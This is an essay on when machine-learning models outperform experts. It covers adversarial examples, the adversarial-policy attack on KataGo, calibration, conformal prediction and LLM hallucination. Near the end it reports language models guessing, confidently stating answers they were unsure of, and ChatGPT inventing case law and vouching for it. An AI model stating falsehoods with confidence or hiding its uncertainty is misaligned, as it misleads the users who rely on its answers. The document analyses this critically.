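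Assessments of the 2024 contest, published in 2025, show that such a lead can be limited to one kind of molecule. At least one team predicted the correct overall fold for each protein domain, the compact unit from which larger proteins are built. Predictions for RNA, a related kind of molecule, were generally poor, and the top groups were all human experts who adjusted their software's output. Much of the difference probably arises because far fewer known RNA structures are available for training.

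Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, point out that AlphaFold succeeded on a problem where performance matters more than understanding. Scientists usually also want to know why something happens. Hogg and Villar write that Ptolemy's model predicted the positions of the planets about as well as Kepler's ellipses, but astronomers preferred Kepler's model because it fitted with other ideas about the Sun and gravity. A drug designer who needs the shape of one protein may need only an accurate prediction, but a biologist studying how proteins fold also needs an explanation.

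Weather forecasting allows an unusually thorough comparison, because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. Conventional forecasts divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate its future from the equations of physics. Learned models instead predict the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in decades of past weather. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The centre began running its own learned model alongside the conventional one in February 2025. For the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami put the average error of five-day storm tracks at 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for the main American physics-based model, which had a poor season.

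Learned weather models are less reliable for rare extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast and other leading learned models on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The European centre's conventional forecast beat them all. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and this error grew with the margin over the old record. This makes sense, because a local record is outside the training data for that place, while the physical equations in a conventional model still apply. Later learned models may do better, but a forecaster who chooses a model by its average score could get its least accurate forecasts on dangerous days.

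Learned weather models also depend on the physics-based models they compete with. GraphCast's training data, and the estimate of current conditions from which it starts each forecast, come from systems that combine observations with a physics-based model.

### Language models against physicians

Takita and colleagues (2025) pooled 83 studies of generative AI in diagnosis, published between June 2018 and June 2024. The models' overall accuracy was 52.1%. They were about as accurate as doctors who did not specialize in the relevant field, but specialists were 15.8 percentage points more accurate. These results are mostly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old.

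*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. One experiment used the records of fewer than 80 real patients at a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced hospital doctors received the same text, and each listed possible diagnoses. Other doctors, who did not know which lists came from the model, compared them with the diagnosis the patient eventually received. With only the information available on arrival, o1 included the right diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds of cases, while the two doctors did so in roughly half. The gap narrowed as more information became available.

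The experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, although two doctors are too few to represent the best in their field. Because o1 dates from 2024, the result probably understates what models can do at the end of 2026. But o1 and the two doctors were given only a written record. Nurses and other doctors had examined the patients, asked the questions and decided what to write down, and Dawes thought people do that part of the work well. The two doctors also had to work without seeing the patients. The experiment does not measure how well a doctor does with a model's help, which a large Swedish trial of mammography tested.

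### What an average leaves open about one case

A model can be more accurate than experts overall but much less accurate for one group of patients. In one of the X-ray collections that Gichoya and colleagues used, 6% of patients were Black. A model that misdiagnosed all of them and was right about everyone else would be 94% accurate, which is more accurate overall than a radiologist who was right about 90% of patients in every group.

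Comparing a model with the average expert can also mislead. Goldberg's typical imitation formula scored 0.31, which was better than the typical psychologist but worse than the best one, who scored 0.39. A specialist who reads that a model outperforms doctors needs to know which doctors it was compared with. The expert may also know something about a case that was not in the data, as in Meehl's example of a man who is predicted to go to the cinema but has just broken his leg.

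Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an expert is right in 80 of the same 100. These scores don't determine how often the expert is right when the two disagree. If the expert makes all 10 of the model's mistakes and 10 others, they disagree only in those 10 others, and the model is right every time. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree in 30 cases, and the expert is right in 10 of them. To find out how often the expert is right, testers have to record both answers for every case and score the disagreements separately.

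## Why a model can be easy to fool and still outperform experts

Many people take adversarial examples as proof that neural networks have no real knowledge of what they classify. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the panda example, compared such networks to a Potemkin village, a false front that convinces only from the usual angles. If that is right, the superhuman results on retinas and electrocardiograms are suspect too. The argument has four steps:

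1. A change too small for a person to notice can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one.
2. A change that small leaves everything relevant to the right answer in place.
3. The model's answers must therefore depend on things that are irrelevant to the right answer.
4. A system whose answers depend on irrelevant things has no real knowledge, however well it scores.

Experiments have established the first step for many models. The second may be false, even though the altered picture still clearly shows a panda, because a picture may contain relevant information that people can't see. If it does, the third step fails too. The fourth is doubtful either way, since a model can have learned a great deal and still have gaps.

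### How the same cues can make a model accurate and fragile

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an invented task in which a tiny change does remove relevant information. A model has to sort cases into two classes, +1 and −1. It has one sturdy cue, which is either +1 or −1 and matches the right answer 95% of the time. It also has many faint cues, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the right answer plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

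One faint cue falls on the right side of zero only 51.2% of the time, so it is almost useless by itself. Averaging all 10,000 divides the noise by √10,000, or 100, but leaves the shift of 0.03 unchanged. The shift is then three standard deviations, so the average gives the right answer 99.87% of the time. In 10,000 cases, a model that averages the faint cues makes about 13 mistakes, while an expert who can see only the sturdy cue makes about 500.

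Suppose an attacker moves every faint cue by 0.06 towards the wrong answer. Nobody would notice this in any single cue, because ordinary noise is about 17 times as large. But the average shift goes from 0.03 to −0.03, and the model's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The expert is still right 95% of the time, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. The model relies on the faint cues, which make it more accurate than the expert when nobody tampers with them but also let an attacker fool it.

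The attack depends on coordinating the changes across many cues. If the attacker moved each cue by 0.06 in a random direction, the changes would mostly cancel out and the average would typically move by only 0.0006. This helps explain why random noise fools networks so much less than deliberate changes do. An attacker who could reach just 1,000 of the faint cues would lower accuracy only to 99.2%.

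No way of combining the cues avoids this problem. After the attack, a +1 case with a correct sturdy cue looks just like an ordinary −1 case whose sturdy cue happens to be wrong, so any rule that gets the ordinary case right must get the attacked one wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a model with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary cases can have at most 19% under attack, and one with at least 96% can have at most 76%. The best accuracy any model can guarantee under attack is 95%, which it achieves by ignoring the faint cues. Adversarial training produces the same result on this task, which raises the number of mistakes on ordinary cases from 13 to 500.

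Similarly, with real images, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, but it reduced accuracy when Tsipras and colleagues used the full datasets.

### What networks learn from features people can't see

The invented task shows only that useful but fragile cues could explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looked for such cues in real photographs. Let f(x) be the value of a feature in image x, y the right answer (+1 or −1) and δ a change the attacker may make to x.

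- A feature is **useful** if the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- A useful feature is **robust** if the average of y · f(x + δ) stays above zero even when the attacker picks the worst δ for each image.

In the invented task, these two averages are 0.90 and 0.84 for the sturdy cue, and 0.03 and −0.03 for a faint one. The faint cue is therefore useful but non-robust. In Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*, Ilyas gives a dog's floppy ear as an example of a robust feature, since the ear still looks floppy after small pixel changes. A non-robust feature might be a faint pattern that indicates the class but is easy to hide or replace.

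The first experiment tested whether a network could learn anything from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training photograph until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, then changed the label to match. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They did this for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and for a subset of the larger ImageNet collection.

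| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the lowest scores but the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call the dogs in the test "cats" and score close to zero, below the 10% that guessing would score on CIFAR-10. A score of 43.7% means that the network learned largely from the invisible alterations, and that what it learned was true of real photographs.

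The second experiment did the reverse and removed the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a new version of each photograph, keeping only the features that this network relied on. Another network, trained on these versions in the ordinary way, resisted attacks much better than usual but lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs. When they built the new versions with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy but almost no resistance to attacks.

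Non-robust features also help explain why an attack on one model can work on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered photographs. Attacks made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these photographs, as one would expect if the networks all pick up the same fragile features.

### Whether one network was just copying another

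Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the first experiment might show only that information had leaked from one network to another. An already trained network had chosen the alterations, so the new labels contained information about that network. To show that the alterations were unnecessary, Wallace briefly trained a network until it was 63.1% accurate on CIFAR-10's test photographs. Wallace then had it label the 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered photographs and their wrong labels was 49.7% accurate on the test photographs.

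A network's labels can pass on what it has learned to another network, even when the labeled pictures are unrelated to its task. Wallace took a network trained to read handwritten digits and used it to label photographs of clothes, so a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained on the clothes and these labels correctly identified 91% of real handwritten digits.

In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that one network can learn features from another but say that this is their own hypothesis. The experiment also worked when the two networks had different designs, so the second can't simply have copied the first one's internal settings. It must have picked up features that are useful on real photographs, since they helped it to classify them. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that Wallace's first network may have associated green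 backgrounds with frogs and so labelled a horse on grass "frog". A second network would learn the same association from that mistake, and the association would often help it to identify frogs correctly.

The reply succeeds on the point that matters here, because whatever leaked was good enough to classify a large share of unseen photographs and so was not noise. But Wallace's results show that a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial changes, so the first experiment is a poor measure of how much an ordinary network depends on non-robust features.

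Other critics narrowed the claim further. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) shows that faint traces of robust features account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% score in the version with random labels. These traces don't affect the version with a fixed rule, where robust features point to the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that neither fool other models nor teach a new network anything useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist but argue that fixing the bugs would not get rid of adversarial examples, because some come from useful features.

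Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a later, more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested whether the features remain useful when a network learns in another way, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. Across four learning methods on CIFAR-10, networks given only robust features kept, at worst, 79% of the accuracy they had with ordinary photographs, while those given only non-robust features kept, at worst, 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one learning method. They also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust photographs had little resistance to stronger attacks, which weakens the second experiment.

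### Artefacts and Goodman's riddle

A feature that predicts the right answer but depends on the learning method is hard to classify as either information or noise. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) proposed a third possibility, that some of these features are artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn hasn't changed. This Doppler effect misleads listeners who don't know about it, but weather forecasters who understand it use it to measure how fast a storm is moving.

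Other features that people can't see may be real. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so a bird's plumage may contain a pattern that other birds see easily but we can't. Buckner thinks we can't yet tell which non-robust features are like the plumage and which are like the horn.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds will be blue after that date. Everyone expects green emeralds, but it is surprisingly hard to say why the evidence supports that. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't settle the matter, because someone who started with "grue" and its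 opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we have always used it.

W. V. Quine gave a more reassuring answer. Evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped our ancestors survive. That gives us some reason to trust the features that seem natural to us but, as Buckner points out, no reason to think that other features are useless. Quine himself expected mature sciences to stop relying on our inborn sense of similarity.

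Goodman's problem applies to every cue a model learns from past cases, because a cue that held in those cases may not hold in new ones. The hospital markers on chest X-rays were a cue like "grue", but a radiologist who noticed them could predict that they would fail at other hospitals. When people can't see the cue, the only evidence that it will last is how well it predicts in new places and at later dates.

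Buckner also suggests training models in several ways and checking whether they all find the same feature. A feature they all find is less likely to be an artefact. Li and colleagues' results suggest that many non-robust features in photographs would fail this check. Such a feature may still be worth using, as the Doppler effect is, but a hospital that relies on one should be ready for it to stop working when the scanner or software changes.

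### A superhuman Go program with a simple weakness

Fragile but useful cues can't explain every failure. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. An attacker can't make invisible changes, because every stone is in plain view and the attacker can influence the opponent only through legal moves.

Go programs clearly contain a lot of real knowledge about the game, since people have learned from them. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move, now famous as Move 37, that went against centuries of accepted wisdom. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the move opened up new strategies for the people who play and study Go.

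*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more positions. The researchers trained an opponent, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could see the network's output for any position, but not the network's parameters.

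The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped this trick. The second used what the researchers call the cyclic attack. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

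The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

People can copy the method. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

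### How later defences fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary almost completely. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the improved program, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. One of the new defences alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other was a new program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research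 organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
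| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. It led KataGo to needlessly give up two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing.

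The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions, compared with 97.3% for the original adversary against the undefended program. Blocking any one known attack was also easy. But the defended programs didn't learn to handle rings in general. A program that had learned to handle some of them could still lose to others, even though human players find the rings in the various attacks much alike and equally easy to deal with.

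Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may rarely encounter rings of this kind, and the copy misjudges them too. More varied opponents might help, though probably not enough on their own. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in another two-player game, training against a range of opponents generally produced players that were harder to exploit. However, an opponent trained to beat any one of these players still won more than half the time.

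### What average accuracy and worst-case failures show

High accuracy on new cases shows that a model has learned information that holds for cases of that kind, whether or not people can see it. A worst-case failure shows that some inputs make the model fail, but not how often those inputs occur. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their own search. The weakness they found had done little harm in years of ordinary use.

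In the invented task, it is possible to calculate how much tampering would cancel out the model's advantage. If attackers alter a share q of the cases, the model's accuracy is

99.87% · (1 − q) + 0.13% · q,

which falls below the expert's 95% once q is more than about 4.9%. With less tampering than that, the fragile model still makes fewer mistakes. They may be worse mistakes, however, because attackers will choose the cases in which they have most to gain.

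In the invented task, no model can reach 99% accuracy without being easy to fool, so the task is a poor guide to cases where a model could be both accurate and hard to fool. Go has no such trade-off, as Tseng and colleagues point out, because the move that saves the ring is also a good move. KataGo's weakness is therefore a gap in its skill, not a necessary result of it. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe a simple classification task in which a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate rule that is easy to fool.

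It is often unclear which situation a real medical or legal model is in. A developer who says that a model has to be fragile to be as accurate as it is should at least be able to show that a more robust version does worse on ordinary cases. Even that would not prove the claim, since the robust version might do worse because of a poor training method.

The two kinds of weakness also differ in what an expert can do about them. When a model depends on faint cues, an expert can't see them and so can't use them to judge whether the model is right. But any competent amateur could see the danger to KataGo's ring, even one who could not have improved on most of its other moves.

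## Whether a model's stated confidence shows when it is wrong

When an expert can't see the cues a model relies on, the model's stated confidence may be the only sign of which answers are wrong. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 scans. If nothing distinguishes those 100, a radiologist has to reread all 1,000 to find them. But if the model makes the same 100 errors and reports low confidence on 150 scans that include 90 of them, the radiologist can find those 90 by rereading only the 150. The other 850 scans would still contain 10 errors.

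### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success. Perfect calibration means that

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC can measure it, as the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

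A model can have either property without the other. The three hypothetical models below each diagnose 1,000 patients, 800 of them correctly.

| Model | Stated confidence | Patients | Right answers | AUROC of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 800 | 760 | 0.875 |
| B | 20% | 200 | 40 | 0.875 |
| C | 99% | 800 | 760 | 0.875 |
| C | 90% | 200 | 40 | 0.875 |

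Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find its errors. A doctor with time to check 200 patients would have to pick them at random and would find about 40 of the model's 200 errors. With model B, the doctor could check the 200 low-confidence patients and find 160 errors.

Model C separates right answers from wrong ones as well as B does, but it is badly calibrated. It is wrong about four in five of the patients for whom it states 90% confidence, and a doctor who trusted that figure would leave them unchecked. A hospital can fix this fairly easily by recording how often answers at each confidence level are right and relabelling "90%" as "20%". Relabelling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones for model A, which gives every patient the same figure.

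### Overconfident neural networks

A network that classifies images scores each possible answer, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses the highest probability as its confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but less well calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer match for how often they were right. They linked this change to larger networks and newer training methods but didn't know why these had that effect.

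Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same positive number T before the network converts the scores to probabilities. If the scores for three diagnoses are 4, 1 and 0, the network's confidence in the first is about 94%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to about 74%. Developers choose T using held-back cases with known answers. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers don't change. When there are only two possible answers, the ranking of cases by confidence doesn't change either, so temperature scaling can improve calibration but not discrimination.

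Temperature scaling can also become less effective when the data change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that calibration error after scaling tended to grow under distribution shift for every model tested. A value of T chosen on one hospital's scans may therefore leave a model overconfident on another's.

Even without a distribution shift, calibration describes only average accuracy. A model can be right about 95% of the cases to which it gives 95% confidence and still be wrong about every case of one rare disease among them. For this reason, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applies temperature scaling and then searches for systematic errors that remain at high confidence. Attackers can also find such errors, as the cyclic attack on KataGo showed.

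### AlphaFold's confidence score

Biologists routinely use the confidence score that AlphaFold gives with its predicted protein structures. The score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each residue (amino acid). It is an estimate, which part of the network learned to make during training, of how well the distances between nearby atoms would match a structure measured in a laboratory. Users generally treat scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 70 as low.

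*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with recently measured protein structures. An error of more than 2 ångströms (Å) often makes an atom's predicted position of little use.

| pLDDT | Share of residues in the study | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
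| 70–80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score separates reliable residues from unreliable ones well: large errors are nearly eight times as common in the lowest confidence band as in the highest. But about two-thirds of all the large errors were in the highest band, because most residues were. A biologist who checked only the low-scoring parts of these proteins would have missed most of the large errors. For comparison, when laboratories measured the same protein in two different crystal forms, 5% of atoms differed in position by more than 2 Å.

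pLDDT isn't meant to detect some of these errors. It scores only local structure, so a section of a protein can have the right shape and a high score but be in the wrong position relative to the rest. AlphaFold reports a separate measure for relative position, the predicted aligned error.

A low confidence score (pLDDT) doesn't always mean that AlphaFold has failed. Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that low pLDDT identified these regions with an AUROC of 0.897. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, sometimes predicts a false structure for a disordered region, but the review *AlphaFold 3* reports that these predictions often score well below 50. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* describes regions that scored below 70 even though the prediction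 seems to have been mostly right.

AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, is least helpful for sequences unlike the natural proteins AlphaFold learned from. Orr and Bateman (2026), in *Folding the unfoldable 2*, tested it on spurious sequences, which are in databases because gene-finding software mistook other DNA for genes. These should not fold into any stable shape. For spurious sequences of 50 residues or fewer, the average pLDDT was 71 with AlphaFold 2 and 81 with AlphaFold 3, so the newer version was more misleading. Beyond 100 residues, real proteins nearly always scored higher than spurious ones. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, report that physically implausible structures, such as very long, sharply bent helices, also often score above 70.

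In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered 200 protein sequences with mutations chosen to be as disruptive as possible. With a fifth of the residues replaced, AlphaFold 3's overall confidence score still averaged 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for high confidence, and the predicted shapes changed little. Feldman and colleagues compared these shapes with AlphaFold's own predictions for the original sequences, not with laboratory measurements, so the study can't show how many were wrong. But the confidence score barely reflected mutations that would probably disrupt many real proteins.

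A biologist studying a natural protein of ordinary length therefore has good reason to use pLDDT as a guide to which parts of the predicted structure to doubt. It is not a reliable guide to whether a mutation will ruin a protein, or whether a short sequence is a protein at all.

### Conformal prediction

A model's confidence score doesn't guarantee how often the model will be right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, adds a guarantee by replacing the single answer with a set of answers that will contain the right one at a chosen rate. For example, a hospital with a model that gives a probability to each possible diagnosis could use the method to produce lists that include the right diagnosis for at least 90% of patients.

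1. The hospital takes 99 patients with known diagnoses who played no part in building the model.
2. For each patient, it notes the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. It sorts these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as its cutoff. Suppose this is 0.15.
4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

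If the model gives pneumonia a confidence of 0.92, the list contains only pneumonia. If it gives pneumonia 0.45, heart failure 0.35 and no other diagnosis more than 0.12, the list contains both pneumonia and heart failure, so the doctor can see that the model doesn't clearly distinguish between them.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient together with the 99 past patients by the probability the model gave to each one's correct diagnosis. If the new patient comes from the same population, they are equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so they have a 90% chance of being in the top 90. Anyone in the top 90 has a correct diagnosis that meets the cutoff. In general, with n past cases and a tolerated error rate α, the cutoff is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the list contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

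This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A poor model just produces longer lists. But the 90% is an average over all patients. If nine in ten patients have common diseases and the lists include the right diagnosis for 95% of them, the lists can include it for only 45% of the other patients and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to lists with a single diagnosis, the ones a busy doctor is most likely to act on.

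Distribution shift breaks the assumption that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model now gives the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 0.15 for only 75% of patients. The lists will miss the correct diagnosis for a quarter of patients, and the hospital won't know until it collects new confirmed diagnoses and recalculates the cutoff.

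### Why language models guess

Language models can express doubt in words or decline to answer, but they often state falsehoods with confidence. These plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

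Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that writing only valid statements is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any model that writes text can also serve as a judge of statements, by accepting those to which it gives a probability above a certain cutoff. With some small correction terms left out, the result is

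rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging.

A model cannot judge which answers are correct when the facts follow no pattern, as with the birthdays of obscure people. For such facts, the proof gives a rough minimum error rate equal to the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is that when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The minimum holds even if the training text contains no errors.

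A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly. The second stage of training, which refines the model's answers, could teach it to give that answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers try to raise scores on benchmarks that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

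Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One guesses and gets about 70 right in total. The other responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, so it ranks lower with 60 right, even though it gives no wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

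c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) With a threshold of 75%, the model that guesses would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, and the one that abstains would still score 60.

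The rule helps only if a model has some usable measure of its own uncertainty, and there is evidence that it does. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the second stage of training, but less so afterwards. This suggests that the second stage can make an existing measure of uncertainty less reliable.

Benchmark scoring is probably not the whole explanation, and Kalai and colleagues support their claim about it mainly with argument rather than an experiment on training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations. One is that people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. The other rests on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't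 know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The two results are compatible if the proof concerns models that have to answer everything, and an expert doesn't need such a model.

### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions that does penalise wrong answers. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with a threshold of 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, scored 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version introduced in October 2026.

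Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means that it answered about 12% wrongly. It declined to answer or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9% or so. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. From the rounded figures, Fable 5.2's rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%, although it answered only about 12% of all the questions wrongly.

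Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they answered fewer than 4% of all questions wrongly. LFM3-1.7B had the next lowest, 8%, but it is a very small model that probably can answer few of the questions correctly and declines most of them. A low hallucination rate can therefore come from good judgement about when to answer or from rarely answering, and readers need the accuracy figure to tell which.

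The best model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, as with a 90% threshold, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A Gemini model with a 4% hallucination rate would score above zero if it answered at least 27% of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if told about the higher penalty, so someone who needs a 90% threshold should state it and test how the model responds.

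A new version of a model isn't always more cautious than the last. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. The company also found "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Claude Opus 5, "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". In such cases the model had some measure of its uncertainty, but the user didn't see it.

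### Invented legal citations

Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that models will get facts like legal citations wrong. Citations have a regular form, with the names of the parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. A model easily learns this form, so a citation it invents looks just like a real one. Learning which case is on which page is harder, because no pattern determines it and many cases appear rarely in the training text.

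The first prominent American case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers on 22 June 2023 and fined them $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists ten instances of fabricated case law from ChatGPT in the lawyers' filings. According to the court's order, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. The lawyer treated that answer as a check, but it came from the same model that had fabricated the cases.

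Penalties can now be much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case because of an attorney's false citations, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them. Nonexistent authorities have also misled an arbitrator, whose award a Quebec court annulled in April 2026 for relying on them.

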